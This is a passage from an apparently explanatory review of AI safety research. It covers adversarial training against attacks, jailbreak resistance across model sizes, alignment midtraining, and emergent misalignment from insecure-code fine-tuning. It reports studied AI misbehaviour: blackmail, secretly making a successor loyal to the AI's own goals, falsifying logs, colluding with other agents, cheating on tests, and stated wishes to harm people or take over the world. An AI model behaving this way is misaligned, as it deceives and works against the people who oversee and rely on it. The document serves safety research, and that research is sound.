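The researchers then trained the classifiers to resist the attack. In each round they attacked the current model, added the attacked examples to the training data with the correct labels, and trained again. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level, although each round took more compute. Larger models that began with an advantage kept it, but it did not grow.

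This training also carried over better to attacks it had not included when the model was larger, but only to a limited extent. Large models kept most of their resistance when the hostile text appeared in a slightly different part of the message, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the attack when the text appeared in a very different part.

Attackers can also use more compute, and at every model size tested, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's compute made the attack succeed more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack, but the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

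The limited evidence from chatbots is similar. Among safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5, larger ones were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Canale cites a 2022 comparison by Ganguli and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF became harder to misuse as they grew, while models without it showed no trend. But Canale also cites *HarmBench*, a 2024 benchmark that found no relationship between size and resistance to attack within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training procedure and data mattered more. Safety training evidently does not guarantee that larger models will be safer.

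### The compute needed to reach a fixed target

Canale's estimate that the compute for correcting a spam filter grows as the 0.60 power of its parameter count comes from a preregistered reanalysis of the data that Howe and colleagues published. It covers eight Pythia models, with two training runs each, and all 16 runs reached the target of 10% or less attack success. The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. Since

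340^0.60 ≈ 33

it needed about 33 times as much compute. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, which corresponds to between 12 and 94 times as much. Counted in training examples, the requirement fell as the −0.42 power of size, so the largest model needed roughly a twelfth as many as the smallest.

The estimates for the other three tasks were also below 1, at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, though the last was too uncertain to classify under Canale's rules. A stricter target of 5% gave almost the same result for spam, 0.58.

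The true exponent may be higher, because the smallest model was trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5. Among the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the change in training mattered. The exponent may also increase with model size, though the evidence for this could be chance (p = 0.06). The largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, about one six-hundredth of the total in DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The models were also classifiers facing one family of attacks, which is very different from agents choosing what to do.

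The exponent also depends on having the right training examples. Canale repeated the analysis for classifiers trained on a weaker kind of attack and tested on the stronger one. No model reached the target, whatever its size, and even at their best the classifiers failed against 15% to 35% of attacks, depending on the task. Scale therefore made relevant examples more effective but did not make up for their absence.

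If agents follow the same pattern, a larger model will need fewer examples of safe tool use than a smaller one, but its developers will still have to notice that the safety data lacks tool use. Kutasov and colleagues applied their methods to every released model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements. They say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, so it is unknown whether 3 million tokens of advice would help a larger model more or less than a smaller one.

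## Pretraining on text about how AI behaves

If a model falls back on its pretraining wherever its safety training has gaps, as Kutasov and colleagues concluded about Claude 4, developers could try to change the pretraining. Web text about AI ranges from research on deceptive models to films about murderous computers. A model trained to predict such text might behave like the AIs it describes when a prompt tells the model that it is an AI, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. This failure would come from the content of the pretraining text, as a model's popular misconceptions and prejudices do. Researchers can test this by changing a small part of the text without changing the model's size.

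### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The last 50 billion tokens were used for midtraining, a stage in which the model still learns to predict text, but from more carefully chosen documents. One model trained on ordinary web text. A second trained on the same text after a keyword filter had removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including most of those that mentioned AI. Other models trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens when they were added throughout training.

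Each of the 4,174 test questions offered a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and the synthetic documents described scenarios like the ones in these questions. It wrote the other 1,503 from textbook chapters, for which the researchers generated no documents, so these questions test whether an effect spreads beyond the scenarios in training.

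The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The models in the last column had gone through the same fine-tuning and preference training, and the prompt described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After later training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
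| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Random guessing would pick the bad action half of the time, so the choices of the model trained on ordinary text were closer to chance than to consistently bad. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices, which suggests that this text does some harm, although the filter also removed neutral articles about robots and machine learning. Adding examples of AI behaving well lowered the rate far more than filtering did. The added documents had the greatest effect on base models when they came in an extra billion tokens at the very end of training, even though this used only about a tenth as many of them.

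The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training, but the harm from the bad ones lasted only when they came late in pretraining. The model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Their later training was a fairly gentle test of whether these effects last, because its safety data mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking.

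Adding the good examples made the models slightly less capable. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the examples were spread throughout training, and to 47% when they came late in training. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the drop could be chance variation between runs.

Models can also reach a low rate on these questions without special documents. OLMo 2 7B, a public model of about the same size, chose the bad action on 8% of the article questions under the same prompt, and OLMo 3 7B did so on 13%. Both had stronger pretraining and different later training, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

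### A larger model with reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents in a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on about 340 million tokens of the good examples, a second on as many tokens of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The documents made no significant difference to the models' general ability.

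After reasoning training, the three models still ranked in the expected order on the questions written by Tice and colleagues. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the good action much more often. According to OpenAI's summary, the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but that fits the other tests better than these questions.

OpenAI also ran seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw deceptive replies. The model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, and the other did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. On all seven tests, both did at least as well as the model trained without the added documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about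 alignment may help a model recognize when alignment is at stake, whichever choice the AI in the document makes.

The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tasks, which tested whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming problems. The model trained on good examples did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with another agent, but worst on one that involved checking long documents.

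The two studies therefore have similar results on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but they differ on how much those results show about a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers use pretraining to improve alignment, while OpenAI found no meaningful improvement in realistic settings. The models in the earlier study were too weak for agent tasks, so it could not have detected a gap between how models answer questions and how they act. OpenAI's experiment does not isolate the effect of model size, because the amount of synthetic text and the later training also changed.

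Training on other documents has worked better in agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI's did not. OpenAI's documents also described isolated choices rather than the character and principles the developer wanted the model to have. Either difference could explain the better result.

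Fiction alone was less successful at a smaller scale. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these helped much less than the documents about high-stakes choices. They suggest that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to draw the lesson from such distant examples. If so, larger models could make better use of the same stories, though nobody has tested them at several model sizes.

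### How easily later training overrides the documents

The documents a model trains on before fine-tuning can determine which goal it learns from ambiguous fine-tuning data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models adopted different values, which fits the earlier calculation with odds.

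By the same calculation, clear evidence can overturn a model's starting preference. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on documents about an imaginary shipping service. Some documents described AI dispatchers who chose crews according to a charter, and others described dispatchers who chose the cheapest crew. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice. With 190 million tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) followed the charter 90% of the time when the two rules disagreed.

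Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter reduced that rate to 13%. The model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it in conversation. Models with 12 and 27 billion parameters were similarly sensitive to conflicting examples, and more midtraining, up to a billion tokens, did not prevent this. If each conflicting example is twice as probable when the goal is profit as when it is the charter, 20 of them are enough to cancel starting odds of a million to one in favour of the charter.

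Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining documents could fill gaps in the fine-tuning data. They demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules in fine-tuning and covered the other two only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. The gain was smaller in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from 26% to 37%. The gain also shrank when the documents described the two rules but included no examples of an AI following them.

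### Bad behaviour that spreads from insecure code

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something much broader than its examples show. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material. How often the effect appears depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 20% on eight questions selected for interesting answers but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

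The teaching examples are an important control because their code was equally insecure. The explanation in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* is that the original data combined the task of writing insecure code with the character of someone who hides flaws on purpose. Every example fitted both, so nothing in the data trained the model to learn the task without the character. The malicious character is a shortcut, like the indoor background in the photographs of cats.

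Pretraining supplies the character. A language model can write in many voices, and its answer y to a prompt x can be treated as a mixture of them:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, character) × P(character | x)

The model's overall rate of harmful answers is the sum of the rates for all the characters it could adopt, each weighted by that character's probability. Suppose a malicious character has a probability of 0.1% before fine-tuning and gives harmful answers half of the time. It adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. If fine-tuning on deceptive code raises the character's probability to 20% for every prompt, it adds 10 points, even on questions about history or personal advice.

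Two other findings support the idea that the trait exists before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one subject and tested them on others. When rates of the trained behavior inside and outside the training subject were rescaled and plotted against each other, they fell close to a straight line, much like the accuracies of image classifiers under distribution shift. Sycophancy spread almost completely, so a model taught to flatter users about legal questions did so about equally often in finance or sport.

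In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose instead that harmful fine-tuning breaks up the model's existing good character without replacing it with a coherent bad one. When they asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many unrelated answers and often named the wrong developer. This is a reason to doubt that every affected model adopts a single villainous character. But GPT-4.1 kept a consistent identity after training on insecure code unless the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, so loss of identity is not a simple explanation for every case. A model could also lose part of its usual character because a malicious one has become more probable.

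### Larger models are not safer

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the effect across GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then measured how much worse the insecure version behaved on 240 unrelated prompts. Only two open models, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion, showed the effect both times. Across all the models, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 (p = 0.012), and rose to 0.90 in a second test with medical data.

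These models differed in more than size. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which has as many parameters as the chat version, showed the effect in only one of its two runs. Models that behaved better before fine-tuning also worsened more, perhaps because they had more room to worsen. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier comparison by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger models were, if anything, less affected (p = 0.07).

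The results for insecure code do not establish a minimum model size for the effect in general. All the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues tested showed it after training on harmful advice, and so did a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the work on removing shortcuts. Mukherjee and colleagues studied five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found mostly the same relationship between how well a model learned the bad behaviour in the training subject and how far it spread. Within that range, a larger model that learned the behaviour equally well spread it about as far. That study cannot show whether the relationship changes above 200 billion parameters. The evidence is mixed on whether scale makes the effect worse, but none of it suggests that scale removes it.

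### Whether better text prevents the spread

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned after each kind of fine-tuning, and no choice of pretraining text consistently did better than the others. The model pretrained on examples of good AI behavior started out better aligned, but the examples didn't make that alignment hard to undo. After the financial fine-tuning, it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

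Training a model on documents written for the purpose can reduce the misalignment that spreads from later fine-tuning on harmful data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a special mode, marked by an invented token, in which an AI was permitted to misbehave. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. On questions outside the training subjects, 17% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents.

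The method did not work reliably in versions of the model with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues think it is sensitive to the training settings, so the failure at the largest size is not good evidence that scale was the obstacle. Prompts that resembled the ones used in fine-tuning could also bring the bad behaviour back. The researchers also tried a simpler method that needed no special midtraining. They told the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gave harmful advice, then left out that instruction. This worked about as well outside the training subjects and better within them.

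### Removing the shortcut during fine-tuning

The work on spurious correlations, from May 2026, removes the general trait while keeping the narrow skill. Its method, GRASP, assumes that the trait pushes the model's weights in much the same direction in every example, whereas the task pushes them in many, since different security flaws require different code. A first round of ordinary fine-tuning reveals the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, given by two vectors u and v. The developer discards that model and fine-tunes the original again, replacing each gradient g with

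g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ × uvᵀ

The subtracted term is the part of g along the direction already found. The model keeps whatever it knew about malicious characters and can still write a convincing villain, but fine-tuning makes it rely on that knowledge less than it otherwise would.

In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code led to misaligned answers 59.1% of the time, or 4.0% when incoherent answers were excluded. The 4.0% is the fairer baseline, since most of the other misaligned answers made little sense. With GRASP, both rates were zero in 800 answers, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced the misalignment rate, excluding incoherent answers, from 2.7% to 0.5%.

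GRASP also reduced a political bias that came from real text. A model fine-tuned on Reddit financial advice, with 70% of the posts leaning right, gave right-leaning answers to unrelated political questions 47.3% of the time, up from 33.6%. GRASP lowered this to 39.7%. But if the intended lesson is simple and the same in every example, removing the strongest direction could remove that lesson, so a developer still has to judge what the direction represents.

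Stopping fine-tuning earlier is an easier remedy. In the comparison by Schreiber and Goldstein, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. The last saved version without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average, though only 75% in the worst case. To use this remedy, developers must test for broad misbehaviour during fine-tuning, but they don't need to know its cause.

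### Scale or a choice of data

The improvement that Tice and colleagues found came from selecting data. Their models all had the same number of parameters and were trained on almost the same amount of text, yet the rate of bad choices ranged from 1% to 74%. More web text of the same kind would not have had this effect. If 60% of the documents about AI behaviour show AI behaving badly, doubling the collection with the same mix of text leaves the share at 60%. Adding one document about good AI behaviour for each existing document about AI behaviour lowers it to 30%.

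The change doesn't require a new pretraining run either. In *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the group that led the study says it is moving away from full pretraining because midtraining "can do the job" and lets the group work with larger models that others have already pretrained.

Scale may affect how much a model learns from the documents. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining changed the behaviour of larger models but not that of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model at any amount they tried, up to 50 million tokens. A model may need to be capable enough to turn a description of good behaviour into a choice of action. But the documents about profit steered the larger models just as effectively as those about the charter, so learning more from such text helps only if the text describes the behaviour developers want.
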